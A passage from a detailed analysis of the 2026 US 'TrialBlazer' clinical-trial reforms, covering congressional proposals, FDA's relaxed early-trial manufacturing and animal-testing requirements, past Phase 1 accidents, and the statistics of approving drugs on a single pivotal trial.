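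The pilot lets FDA try a version of this idea without waiting for Congress to vote, but FDA can also end the pilot at any time. A pathway in statute would last until Congress changed it, so it would be a safer basis for a company planning where to run trials three years from now.

Members of both parties want something similar. Cooley reviewed the proposals in July, and Schell updated part of the list in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* on 3 November 2026.

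| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap by Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican (February 2026) | Pilot faster clearance of low-risk Phase 1 trials, on Australian lines | Recommendation |
| Clinical Trial Modernization Act, S. 4440 (29 April) | Reduce the financial and practical barriers to joining a trial | Introduced and referred to the Senate Finance Committee |
| Cures in Care Initiative by Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat (May) | Pilot oversight of early trials by outside organisations that FDA would certify in advance | Discussion draft |
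| Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act, H.R. 9190 (8 June) | Widen access to some experimental treatments made for individual patients | Introduced |
| House Appropriations Committee report on FDA's 2027 budget | Direct FDA to simplify its IND requirements and encourage it to test an Australian-style notification scheme | Report language without the force of law |

The two proposals with bill numbers do not deal with the IND. S. 4440 is about the costs of taking part in a trial, and H.R. 9190 is mainly about treatment outside ordinary trials. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in January 2027. The ideas closest to what FDA asked for are in Cassidy's recommendations, Auchincloss's draft and the committee's report. As they stand, none of these can change the law.

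Beyond early trials, Auchincloss's draft would also have ARPA-H and NIH set up at least three platforms for running trials where patients already get their care, with an emphasis on providers outside universities (Office of Rep. Auchincloss, 2026).

Cooley suggests that these ideas could still move forward through the annual spending bills or the renewal of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that help to fund FDA's reviews. Congress has to deal with both regularly, so a new pathway is more likely to become law as part of one of them than as a separate bill. FDA also has reason to listen to a committee that helps to set its budget, even when the committee's report is not law.

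### First reactions

The Milken Institute (2026), a think tank that works on medical research policy, welcomed the plan on the day of its launch. Esther Krofah, its head of health, called the slow pace of trials "a fixable infrastructure problem, not a scientific one". Krofah was at Kennedy's roundtable, so the support was unsurprising. The institute wants every American to have the chance to take part in research, and it wants participation made easier for patients and clinicians. It also asks HHS to appoint a coordinator for the federal work. This last request identifies a real gap, because the roadmap spreads its actions over five agencies and puts no named official in charge of them.

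FDD's *HHS Proposes Clinical Trial Reform To Catch Chinese Biotech Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington national security think tank, called the proposal a significant step but said HHS would need to provide more regulatory certainty for the plan to be fully effective. This criticism is fair, because the package consists mostly of drafts and questions.

The law firm Hogan Lovells soon told drug manufacturers that the most important parts of the package were FDA's actions on timelines and the inspector general's questions about payments. Cooley, another law firm, urged small and mid-size companies in particular to send comments while the terms were still open.

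Coverage of the launch repeated HHS's doubtful statistics. Applied Clinical Trials' *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer to Restore US Leadership in Clinical Research* (2026) gave China's share of the world's trials in 2024 as 39%, a figure it took from the newspaper The Hill. Ropes & Gray gave the same figure, citing the roadmap.

Anthony Corso of Veeva Systems told Schell that the year's federal efforts were "real progress for the industry", but that trial networks would work only with modern, standardised technology. Veeva sells software for clinical trials, so it stands to gain if the government agrees. Schell, who edits a trade magazine for people who run trials, was less sure that any of the initiatives would change how trials are done.

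### More contact from a smaller agency

The plan gives FDA more work while the agency has fewer staff. FDA has promised live answers by telephone, feedback on parts of an IND before the whole is ready, a tracker that shows when it has reviewed a protocol change, and more guidance. In the roadmap, HHS acknowledges that FDA's reviewers already handle "substantial and growing portfolios", but does not say how many people will do the new tasks or where the money will come from.

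If FDA is short of reviewers, sponsors would probably notice first in delayed pre-IND meetings and slower answers to informal questions, the early contacts that TrialBlazer is meant to improve. These are easier to postpone than the formal 30-day review, which managers have every reason to finish on time because a trial can go ahead if FDA misses the deadline.

HHS has given only a partial reply. On the launch-day call, a senior official whom HHS did not allow journalists to name told Fierce Biotech that the work had begun "long, long before" Makary left and that career staff were leading many of the projects. This addresses whether the reforms would survive a change of commissioner, but not whether FDA has enough people to carry them out. It also relies on the career staff, who had lost many of their senior members.

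Under the pilot, hospitals, contract research organisations and other outside institutions would help sponsors prepare their files, so FDA's reviewers could concentrate on the parts that need them most. This would save reviewers time if the files arrive better prepared, but it could add to their work if they have to read the outside advice and then do the same analysis themselves.

FDA filled some of its gaps in September, when it named permanent directors for its drug and biologics centres. Diamantas said that they would help FDA to "attract and retain best-in-class talent" while building up its workforce, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS (2026). Davis, the new head of the drug centre, had been its acting director since May and had first joined FDA as a reviewer in 2016.

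The top job remained unsettled. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, after support among Republican senators wavered, as reported in Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support from Senate* (2026). Diamantas then resigned with effect from 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026), in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Kennedy chose Sara Brenner to replace him, a physician whom Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, describes as a vaccine sceptic. (MAHA is short for Make America Healthy Again, Kennedy's political movement.)

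Brenner is the third person to lead FDA in seven months. Little of FDA's part in TrialBlazer is written into regulation, so she could drop or rewrite most of it without a new rule or a vote in Congress.

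## June 2026: What FDA asks for before the first human dose

FDA accepts part of the blame for the unnecessary work in American INDs. HHS writes in the roadmap that the agency has never clearly explained what it needs before a first-in-human trial, so sponsors who fear a clinical hold have to guess and tend to submit more than the agency needs.

Lack of information can't fully explain why sponsors submit more than FDA asks for, since FDA published guidance on the contents of a Phase 1 application in 1995 and on making drugs for Phase 1 trials in 2008. HHS notes that companies submit more than six months of stability data even though existing guidance asked only for enough to cover the trial. Sponsors who submitted more either couldn't find the guidance or didn't trust reviewers to follow it.

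Some companies also do the extra work by choice. Koo, an interviewee in PharmaVoice, described sponsors who "push to have an already commercial-ready process in phase 1", which Koo thought was probably unrealistic. These sponsors may hope to avoid proving later that tablets from a new process match the old ones.

### The evidence for 6 to 12 months

HHS and FDA describe the promised time saving differently. The roadmap gives it as "up to 6 to 12 months", which seems to cover the whole IND, including the animal studies. FDA's own list of TrialBlazer actions omits "up to" and attributes the saving to manufacturing data alone. FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, the page that explains the manufacturing changes, gives "up to 12 months". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) describes the saving as a cut in a drug's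 overall development time, and traces it to HHS's press release and Kennedy's Fox News article.

None of these documents describes a method, cites a sample of applications or names a company that saved the time. FDA holds the INDs, so it could produce better evidence by counting how many of a few hundred recent ones contained data that the new page makes unnecessary. It has not published such a count.

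The figure is plausible for some companies. Suppose a company used to wait for six months of stability data on an antibody and now waits for one month of data, which FDA says is generally enough if the antibody shows no sign of breaking down. The company files five months earlier if nothing else holds it up. But if its toxicology results arrive in the fourth month, it saves only two months. Savings on different parts of the file therefore can't simply be added together, and a company could save a full year only if it had been doing more than FDA requires on several parts.

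If the drug succeeds, the company also still has to do most of the manufacturing work later, because it needs a commercial process and validated tests before it can sell anything. Arnold & Porter's "overall" may therefore be too generous. The main benefit is that companies never have to do the postponed work for drugs that fail, and most drugs that enter Phase 1 never reach the market. This is a good argument for FDA's approach even if the 12-month figure is wrong.

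### Less paperwork on manufacturing

FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications*, a seven-page table, lists what a first IND for a small-molecule drug such as the lung tablet must include and what can wait. The company must still give the basic facts about the drug, including the solvents and catalysts used to make it. It does not have to choose the commercial manufacturing route or the final form of the tablet yet. It must describe the tests it uses to check each batch, but it does not have to send the data that formally validate them.

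HHS says in the roadmap that stability data need to cover only the length of the trial, but FDA says that even this may not be necessary at the start. The lung company can use results from a representative batch instead of the batch its volunteers will take. If those results don't cover the whole trial, it can offer other evidence that the tablets will last, and promise to keep testing them.

FDA has also relaxed its expectations on impurities, but less so. The company must outline the impurities it has found or expects, including any that might cause mutations. In trials of up to 14 days, FDA concentrates on known mutagens and a few especially potent chemical groups. In longer trials, it also asks about impurities that are suspect only because of their structure. The company does not need to bring every impurity within the usual international thresholds, or assess the risk from metals and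 nitrosamines (chemicals that include several probable carcinogens).

HHS justifies this on the grounds that early batches are usually made under tight control for small, short trials. That is reasonable, but the sponsor still has to decide how much detail is enough. The safety concerns listed in FDA's slides on manufacturing include an "impurity profile insufficiently characterized", too little batch data and stability problems. A company can therefore skip an exhaustive impurity profile, but the one it submits must still be sufficient. The new table helps by naming the kinds of impurity that matter, though many of its entries are qualified with "generally" or "may not". FDA also still asks for "final specifications" for the trial product on its web page, a few paragraphs below the new text on minimum requirements.

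FDA wants companies developing gene therapies to reuse what they already know. HHS complains that some sponsors run a complete set of manufacturing and safety studies for each new product, even when they use standard methods. In June 2026, FDA published a draft guidance on when earlier results can replace new studies. For example, a company's two gene-editing treatments might use the same fatty particle and cutting enzyme, and differ only in the short strand of RNA that guides the enzyme to a gene. For the second treatment, the company might be able to reuse its data on making the particle and on where the particle goes in the body. It would still have to check whether the new guide sends the enzyme to the wrong place.

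Reuse favours companies that already have a product, though HHS says that unclear rules hurt small companies most. A start-up with its first gene therapy has no earlier file to draw on and may not be free to use a competitor's. In comments FDA requested on its antibody guidance, the biotech company Genentech asked when a sponsor could cite safety findings on a known target without the owner's permission (Craven, 2026, *Stakeholders ask FDA to expand guidance on streamlining testing*).

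### Fewer animal studies

INDs for small-molecule drugs have traditionally included toxicology data from two animal species. HHS now says that one species could be enough in certain cases, and that other methods could sometimes replace animals entirely. It sees little point in further animal work when enough human data already exist, when animals are known to be uninformative for that kind of product, or when the drug belongs to a class with predictable toxic effects. FDA can make this change without a new rule because federal law requires safety data but does not specify which tests or species a company must use.

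FDA plans to weigh population risk, which depends on who will take the drug, and pharmaceutical risk, which depends on the drug itself. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit, while patients with a life-threatening disease and no good treatment may reasonably accept more uncertainty. Pharmaceutical risk is higher for a new target or a new type of molecule than for a familiar one. HHS gives no scores or cut-offs for either risk, so a sponsor can't tell from them alone which studies it can skip.

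Reviewers would then make a "weight of evidence" judgement, considering everything known about the drug together instead of checking for a fixed set of studies. The evidence might include how the drug works, what its target does in the body, and how similar drugs affected animals and people. The drug industry's main trade group, PhRMA, asked FDA to explain how it will reach these decisions and where in the IND the assessment belongs, according to Craven. Without that explanation, sponsors may find the new approach harder to predict than the old list of studies.

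#### Antibodies and cancer drugs

FDA's December draft guidance, *Monoclonal Antibodies* (2025), covers antibodies that bind to a single target, except those for cancer. Antibodies are large proteins that seldom act on anything but their target, so most of the harm they cause is an exaggerated form of their intended effect. FDA therefore thinks knowledge of the target can replace some animal studies. It recommends that companies generally not run studies longer than three months in monkeys, dogs and mini-pigs, provided they have three-month results and a weight-of-evidence assessment.

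This could spare many monkeys, but few first human doses will happen sooner because of it. Companies usually need such long studies to support months of treatment, which tends to come after the first trial. Some of the draft's exceptions matter more before the first dose. FDA says no animal toxicology is warranted if the antibody has no effect in any test species, or if substantial data on earlier antibodies against the same target show that animals failed to predict harm in people. If an antibody works in both rodents and larger animals as it does in people, studies in one rodent species may be enough.

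Genentech worried that FDA might accept a short study for the first IND but later reject it as insufficient for Phase 2 or 3. It thought companies would therefore run the six-month study anyway, to avoid a later hold. The Humane World Action Fund, an animal welfare group, wanted FDA to require companies to discuss their plans early, because it thought voluntary discussions would preserve old habits. It also wanted targets for reducing the use of monkeys.

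FDA's cancer guidance, *Oncology Pharmaceuticals* (2026), came out in May and also deals mainly with three-month studies. For antibodies that block PD-1 or PD-L1 to turn the immune system against tumours, a written assessment could replace the three-month study. For antibodies that carry a cell poison to the tumour, the study could use only rodents if the poison is well understood and causes most of the side effects. Drug companies and laboratory animal groups both asked for flexibility in choosing between animal tests and other data, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*.

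#### Human cells and computer models

FDA uses the term "new approach methodologies" for tests on human cells, tests of chemical reactions and computer models that can reduce or replace animal testing. FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a draft on these methods, appeared in March. To validate a method, a developer should define the question it answers and show that it reflects human biology, gives reliable results and is good enough for the decision FDA has to make. A model of liver damage, for example, should contain the main types of liver cell and keep working long enough to imitate repeated doses.

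So far, most of the methods that FDA accepts in place of animal studies have narrow uses. *CDER Streamlined Nonclinical Studies and Acceptable New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)*, an inventory from FDA's drug centre, includes laboratory-grown human skin for testing irritation. For cancer drugs, heart cells grown from human stem cells can replace an animal study of dangerous heart rhythms. But the entry on seizures says only that suitable methods "could hypothetically be developed". Nothing in the inventory is a general substitute for studying a new drug in a whole animal, although ARPA-H is paying for better models of toxicity.

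None of the three drafts appears to have become final by early December 2026. On 21 September, FDA issued a rule that replaces terms such as "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests". This brings the regulations into line with a 2022 law that already let companies use methods other than animal tests. FDA (2026) says that the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. FDA issued it as a direct final rule, along with a matching proposal in case serious objections forced it to withdraw the rule.

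Other countries' regulators may limit the effect. RAPS reported in *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* that a group of experts found FDA's campaign against unnecessary animal testing had made a difference in its first year, but expected problems in scaling it up and getting countries to agree. A company planning trials in several countries may still run an animal study if one of the other regulators expects it.

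### A familiar antibody and a new kind of tablet

Suppose the lung tablet acts on a protein that no earlier drug has targeted. A second company has an antibody against a target that several approved antibodies already block. The new antibody works in monkeys but not in rodents, and tests in monkeys predicted the side effects of the earlier antibodies reasonably well. Both companies plan a four-week trial in healthy volunteers, so the population risk is the same and only the pharmaceutical risk differs.

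The table draws on FDA's drafts, inventory and manufacturing tables, and on long-standing international practice. The antibody's manufacturing requirements come from a second version of FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications*, which covers proteins made in living cells. FDA could ask either company for more than the table lists.

| Question | Antibody, familiar target | Lung tablet, new class |
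|---|---|---|
| Does it act on its target? | Laboratory tests, and proof that it works in monkeys | Laboratory and animal tests |
| What harm does it do over a few weeks? | One study, in monkeys | Normally two studies, in a rodent and a larger animal |
| Does it affect the heart, breathing or nerves? | Extra measurements in the same monkeys | Cell tests for heart rhythm, plus measurements in animals |
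| Are its breakdown products harmful? | Generally no study, because the body digests it like other proteins | Laboratory comparison of how humans and animals break it down |
| Can it damage DNA? | Generally no study | Cell tests |
| Is the product clean? | Tests for viruses and microbes, with some virus-removal data reused from similar products | An outline of impurities, including possible mutagens |
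| Does it keep? | At least one month of data | Data in proportion to a four-week trial |
| What can wait? | Any three-month study in monkeys | Studies of about six months in rodents and nine months in a larger animal |

The antibody needs fewer studies, but little of that is new, since international guidance from 2012 already allowed testing in a single species when only one was relevant. The second company would benefit most if the earlier antibodies had shown that monkeys were poor predictors, because it could then skip the monkey study too. The lung company has more to gain from dropping a species but is less likely to get permission, because nobody knows what blocking its target does to people. Its clearest gain is having to submit less manufacturing information.

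If the tablet were for advanced cancer, FDA would not expect separate studies of its effects on the heart, breathing and nerves unless there was a specific reason for concern. The longest general toxicity study would need to last only three months.

### Protocol changes and a telephone line

A sponsor often has to amend its protocol after filing the IND, perhaps to add a dose or relax the rules on who can join. HHS cites one of its own studies, which found that 45% of amendments were somewhat or completely avoidable. HHS does not say how many were completely avoidable, or how many involved Phase 1 trials, where researchers have good reason to change the plan as they learn about the drug. A related HHS study estimated that simpler protocols and fewer amendments could together cut the cost of bringing a drug to market by up to 22%.

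FDA plans to advise sponsors on writing protocols that leave room for change, including better advice on choosing and raising doses. It also plans an online tracker that shows when its staff have reviewed an amendment and decided to take no action. Sponsors can often go ahead without waiting for FDA, but many hesitate because they can't tell whether FDA has no objection or hasn't read the amendment yet. The tracker would remove that doubt, but it could also cause delays if cautious sponsors who now go ahead without an answer start waiting for the status to change. FDA's list of actions, which it updated in the autumn, does not mention the tracker.

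FDA has opened its Phase 1 web page, the *Phase 1 Investigational New Drug (IND) Navigator*. It mostly gathers existing material, such as searchable guidance documents, training courses and the regulations, along with the new manufacturing tables. This is useful because, as HHS admits, some requirements are "documented but difficult to locate and interpret", and companies without regulatory staff may spend millions on advisers who can find them.

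The contact centre takes questions by telephone and email. Its staff answer general questions and pass those about a particular disease or product to the relevant review division. The lung company could ask how much stability data a four-week trial normally needs and get an answer without waiting for a pre-IND meeting. It would still need the meeting to find out whether its toxicology results support its planned dose. FDA has not said how many people have used the service or how quickly the review divisions reply.

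### Would a shorter file miss a dangerous drug?

Some of the studies companies skip might have revealed a danger. Two European trials went badly wrong after animal studies looked reassuring.

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells in a new way. Within hours, all six had a severe immune reaction and their organs began to fail, though they survived. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times higher, but researchers later found that the monkeys lacked the antibody's target on an important type of immune cell. Tests on human cells, with the antibody dissolved in liquid, had given no clear warning either. After the accident, researchers fixed the antibody to a surface instead, and the cells reacted strongly.

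In January 2016, a volunteer in the French city of Rennes died after repeated doses of BIA 10-2474, an experimental drug for pain and other conditions. Four other volunteers had neurological symptoms. The company had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. Later work on human cells showed that the drug blocked several enzymes besides its target, though nobody has proved that this caused the injuries.

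The Rennes trial supports FDA's view that adding species does not guarantee safety, and the later cell work suggests that human cells can reveal effects that animal studies miss. The London trial shows that a human-cell test can also be falsely reassuring if it is designed wrongly. Neither case shows that companies can do without animal studies. Developers usually drop a drug that poisons animals, so nobody can count the disasters that these studies prevent.

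TGN1412 would have scored badly on both parts of FDA's assessment because it was a new kind of drug and was given to healthy people, so reviewers should have asked for more evidence than usual. But the developer believed that monkeys were a suitable species, and a weight-of-evidence assessment that relied on the same belief could have reached the same conclusion. This objection applies less to the manufacturing changes, since British investigators found no fault in how TGN1412 was made.

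How doctors run the trial also matters. In London they started the infusions about ten minutes apart, too quickly to learn from the first man's reaction. Waiting longer would have protected most of the group, whatever the animal studies had shown. FDA can still place a hold on a trial that doses everyone at once.

Choosing the starting dose was another problem. Since 2006, regulators have encouraged companies with high-risk drugs to start at the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that seemed safe in animals. A new FDA draft explains how to estimate that dose with a computer simulation of the drug's effects on the body. This is probably safer than relying on monkeys alone, but the simulation depends on knowing how the drug's target behaves in people, which is often still unknown for a new class of drug.

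FDA replies that it is widening the choice of tests without lowering the standard of evidence. "Our goal is not to replace one rigid approach with another," Diamantas said when the September rule came out, adding that animal studies would continue where appropriate. FDA also says that validated alternatives have, in several cases, predicted human responses better than unvalidated animal models. But its March draft lets companies submit unvalidated alternatives too, as long as they suit the question and reviewers consider them alongside the other evidence. Reviewers who have doubts can still ask for an animal study.

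## June 2026: One pivotal trial instead of two

Even if the lung tablet gets through its early trials, the company has to prove that it works before FDA approves it. TrialBlazer is mostly about the start of human testing, but at the launch FDA also published two revised draft guidances about the final stage. One explains when a company can win approval with a single pivotal trial, a late trial meant to establish whether a drug works. The other covers master protocols, in which a single trial tests several drugs or several groups of patients.

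Neither document would get a drug to its first human dose sooner. They could still make an early-stage drug more attractive to investors, because late trials cost the most. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million per pivotal trial.

### What the law requires

Federal law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug works. These studies must separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Researchers usually compare the drug with something else, assign patients at random, hide which treatment each patient gets, and choose the main measure and analysis in advance.

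The wording dates from 1962, and FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) defends requiring two trials as a form of replication. A single good result may be due to luck or a flaw in that trial, and a second trial helps rule this out.

In 1997 Congress added a second option, which lets FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if it decides, "based on relevant science", that the two together are enough. FDA explained how it would use this power in a 1998 guidance and in drafts from 2019 and 2023, so the 2026 policy did not need a new law.

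### From a "default" to a draft

Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's biologics centre, announced in February 2026 that one trial would be the agency's new default. FDA kept the policy after they left but described it more cautiously. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains how sponsors "can rely on" one trial and leaves the decision on each application to the agency. HHS went further, writing in its press release that one good trial with confirmatory evidence "will generally be sufficient" in many cases.

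Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats the draft as a real reversal of the default, which might mean FDA reviewers have to justify requesting a second trial. That may happen in practice, but the draft is non-binding and reviewers can still ask for one.

The draft's wording is stricter than the 2019 version's in one respect, because FDA now states that every sponsor with only one trial must also provide confirmatory evidence. The 2019 version discussed when one trial could be the legal and scientific equivalent of two, but FDA removed that passage because it may have caused confusion. How much the change adds in practice depends on what FDA accepts as confirmation.

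### What counts as confirmation

FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other well-controlled trials. These might test the same drug in a closely related disease or in a later stage of the same cancer. They might also test approved drugs in the same class, if those drugs work in a similar way and had consistent effects.

A company without such evidence needs a "highly persuasive" trial. The trial should measure something that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, and have enough participants to show a convincing effect. The results should be consistent across secondary measures and most groups of patients, and little data should be missing. If the trial meets this standard, FDA expects that the early results that justified running it may be enough confirmation.

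FDA may be more flexible with severe or rare diseases that have no good treatment. For a disease with a single genetic cause, it might accept laboratory evidence that the drug corrects the defect. If a trial shows a large gain in survival, separate records of how quickly untreated patients die could support that finding. Prasad and Makary's list of acceptable evidence was looser and included animal models and data from related drugs without ranking them.

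No earlier drug has acted on the lung tablet's target, so the company has no related trials to cite and would probably need a highly persuasive trial. The company with the antibody against a familiar target has stronger scientific support, since several similar antibodies already work. But in an ordinary application for a biological medicine, it cannot legally rely on FDA's earlier findings about a competitor's product, and it would need the competitor's permission to use the data. A company with a chemical drug can rely on such findings, but may then face delays from the competitor's patents and exclusive rights. Arnold & Porter wants FDA to explain where general scientific knowledge ends and another company's data begin.

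FDA may still recommend a second trial if the first left out people likely to take the drug, included too few people to judge safety, or had another specific weakness. Even then, the sponsor can propose a different single trial that fixes the problem. Prasad and Makary also reserved the right to ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, or when the trial measures a short-term or surrogate outcome (a stand-in for how patients feel, function or survive, such as a blood count). For a poorly understood mechanism, the draft instead says FDA may want stronger statistical proof from the one trial.

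The draft also relates to TrialBlazer's aim of keeping research in the United States. A highly persuasive trial that runs in several countries should include "a sufficient number" of American patients, but FDA does not say how many that is.

### How often a useless drug would pass

A trial normally succeeds if its one-sided p-value is below 0.025. A drug with no effect therefore has a 2.5% (1 in 40) chance of passing one trial by luck, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Prasad and Makary give these chances as 250 in 10,000 and 6 in 10,000.

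Drugs that work can also fail trials. If a trial has 90% power, an effective drug passes it 90% of the time and passes two such trials 81% of the time.

The share of passing drugs that are useless depends both on these rates and on how many drugs were useless to begin with. The table applies the rates to 100 drugs that enter pivotal trials.

| Drugs that work, out of 100 | Trials required | Effective drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of those that pass |
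|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | 45 | 1.25 | 2.7% |
| 50 | Two | 40.5 | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| 10 | One | 9 | 2.25 | 20% |
| 10 | Two | 8.1 | 0.06 | 0.7% |

If half of the drugs tested work, a single trial works well. For every 100 drugs tested, requiring a second trial would keep out about 1.2 useless drugs but also reject 4.5 good ones, and each second trial would cost tens of millions of dollars. If only a tenth work, one in five drugs that pass a single trial is useless. A second trial would then keep out 2.2 useless drugs and reject 0.9 good ones.

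Prasad and Makary argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, and that modern biology gives better reasons to expect a drug to work. In the table's terms, they think today's drugs are closer to the 50 than to the 10. They are probably right for some diseases and wrong for others, and they give no success rates to support this view.

#### How much the confirmatory evidence has to do

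An effective drug is 36 times as likely to pass a trial as an ineffective one (90% against 2.5%). The confirmatory evidence would have to distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones equally well to fully replace a second trial.

A weaker test can still help a lot. Suppose only 10 of the 100 drugs work, and confirmatory evidence is found for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The share of false successes falls from 20% to 2.7%, the same as when half of the drugs work. But if the evidence is also found for 45% of the drugs that don't work, the share falls only to 11%. Evidence that a drug hits its target could easily be this weak, because many drugs hit their targets without helping patients.

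The confirmatory evidence also has to be new. Early results help determine whether a drug belongs to a group in which half of drugs work or one in which a tenth do. If FDA then counts the same results as confirmation, it uses them twice. This is the main weakness of the "highly persuasive" option, in which the early results may be the only confirmation and the trial itself has to supply nearly all the new evidence.

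FDA recognises part of this problem. It writes in the draft that a threshold of 0.025 may be too weak for a single trial if the drug was unlikely to work in the first place, but it doesn't say what the threshold should be. To match the protection of two trials, a single trial would need a threshold of 1 in 1,600. By the standard formula for sample size, it would need about 1.6 times as many patients as an ordinary trial to give a good drug the same 81% chance of passing, or 1.9 times as many for a 90% chance. The company would therefore need 3% to 20% fewer patients than for two ordinary trials, so most of the reduction in patients from dropping the second trial comes from accepting weaker statistical proof.

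FDA may also loosen the threshold for severe diseases with no good treatment, where rejecting a useful drug does more harm. If 10 drugs in 100 work, doubling the threshold to 0.05 while keeping the power at 90% would raise the share of successful trials whose drugs don't work from a fifth to a third. FDA says many patients with such diseases have told it they would accept less certainty for earlier access.

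The calculation overstates the advantage of two trials in some ways. It assumes the trials are independent, but two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, as FDA points out. It also assumes the drug has to pass both. RAPS (2023) reported on a study of 21 approvals of drugs that had missed a main goal in a trial. In 13 of them, FDA cited success in another pivotal trial. If a company runs two trials and needs to pass only one, a useless drug has nearly a 1 in 20 chance of passing, which is higher than with a single trial.

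### Most new drugs already have only one

The two-trial standard had been weakening for decades. According to RAPS's *Almost half of all new drug approvals in 2018*, a little over a third of the uses FDA approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012 were supported by a single pivotal trial. Later counts are higher.

| Approvals | Share with one trial | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Almost half | RAPS |
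| 2022, 37 drugs | 65% | *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals* |
| 2024 | 69% | Narayan and colleagues |
| 2024, 54 drugs | 72% | Sanchez and colleagues |

The 2022 figure comes from *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals*, which found that 24 of the 37 drugs relied on a single study. Using FDA records and ClinicalTrials.gov, Narayan and colleagues found that the share of new drugs with three or more trials behind their approval fell from 59% in 2016 to 6% in 2024.

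The paper's averages are less reliable than these percentages. It says that one diabetes drug with nine trials raised the 2023 average from 1.85 trials per approval to 2.49. A single drug could raise the average that much only if FDA had approved about 11 drugs that year, but it approved several times as many. The averages probably give extra weight to drugs with many registered studies. The paper also says that it cannot show whether policy changes caused the decline.

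Sanchez, Wright and Agboola of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, which assesses the value of medicines, examined both the number and the quality of the trials in *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting FDA Approval of Novel Agents in 2024*. For 28% of the drugs, the only pivotal evidence came from trials with no comparison group. The median number of participants was 193. Even if all 193 took the drug, there would be an 82% chance that none of them would experience a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, though earlier trials add some safety data.

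None of these counts follow the drugs after approval, so they can't show whether drugs approved on one trial turned out worse. They also mix very different drugs: in the 2024 group, 31% were for cancer and 61% had orphan status, which is given to drugs for rare diseases. Hege, who develops cancer drugs, told BioSpace for *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that a debate with a colleague in the 1990s had settled the matter, and that "since then, I have never run two trials for approval."

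The new policy should therefore matter most for common diseases, as the medical journal AJMC points out. In effect, FDA is offering companies outside cancer something close to what cancer companies already had. FDA's cancer centre has also been added to the two centres named on the 2019 draft's title page, according to AMR.Solutions' *FDA Jun 2026 draft rev. 1 vs. Dec 2019 draft* (2026).

### The argument over the second trial

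Prasad and Makary's best argument is that counting trials is a poor way to judge evidence. Two trials that compare a new drug with an outdated treatment can both succeed without showing that the drug beats what American patients now take. Prasad and Makary also say that reviewers with only one trial to read could examine it more closely, which matters at an agency that has lost so many staff. But the risk that two trials share a flaw is a better reason to run two different trials than to run only one. FDA writes in the draft that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than an exact repeat.

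Their main example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect was so large that it later showed up in national death rates. Few drugs have effects this large. A second trial is most useful for a drug with a modest effect, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The old two-trial standard also did not prevent imatinib's approval.

Aaron Kesselheim, who studies drug regulation, warned years before the new policy that a drug approved on one trial may work less well than expected. He was most concerned about trials that have no comparison group, are not blinded, or use unvalidated surrogate measures. He suggested telling patients when a drug has only one trial behind it and formally reviewing such drugs later, but noted that companies often complete FDA's required post-approval studies late or not at all. Prasad and Makary say FDA is rolling out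 the policy alongside an effort to collect better data on drugs already in use. The draft does not make approval on one trial conditional on such data.

Former senior officials also criticised how FDA developed and announced the change, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. BioSpace's *It’s Official* reported that the dispute had pushed out at least one high-ranking official. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, legal experts said it was unclear whether FDA could ignore the two-trial standard altogether. The June draft is easier to defend than the February article, because the law calls for FDA to decide, based on science, whether one trial is enough, and the draft leaves room to do that for each drug.

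Some observers doubt that the policy will change much. Prasad and Makary predicted a "surge" in drug development, which BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) calls unlikely. Prasad and Makary reply that defaults influence people even when exceptions are available. That may be true of companies working on heart disease or diabetes, which have had less reason to expect approval with one trial. But these companies often need large trials anyway, because relatively healthy patients will take the drug for years and FDA wants enough data to show that long-term use is safe.

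### Master protocols

A master protocol is a single plan that covers several substudies, each of which tests one drug in one disease or type of patient. The substudies can share hospitals, procedures and oversight. (A seamless trial is different, since it takes a drug from one phase to the next without stopping.) FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026) describes three main types:

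- An umbrella trial tests several drugs for one disease.
- A basket trial tests one drug in several diseases or subtypes.
- A platform trial keeps running while drugs join and leave.

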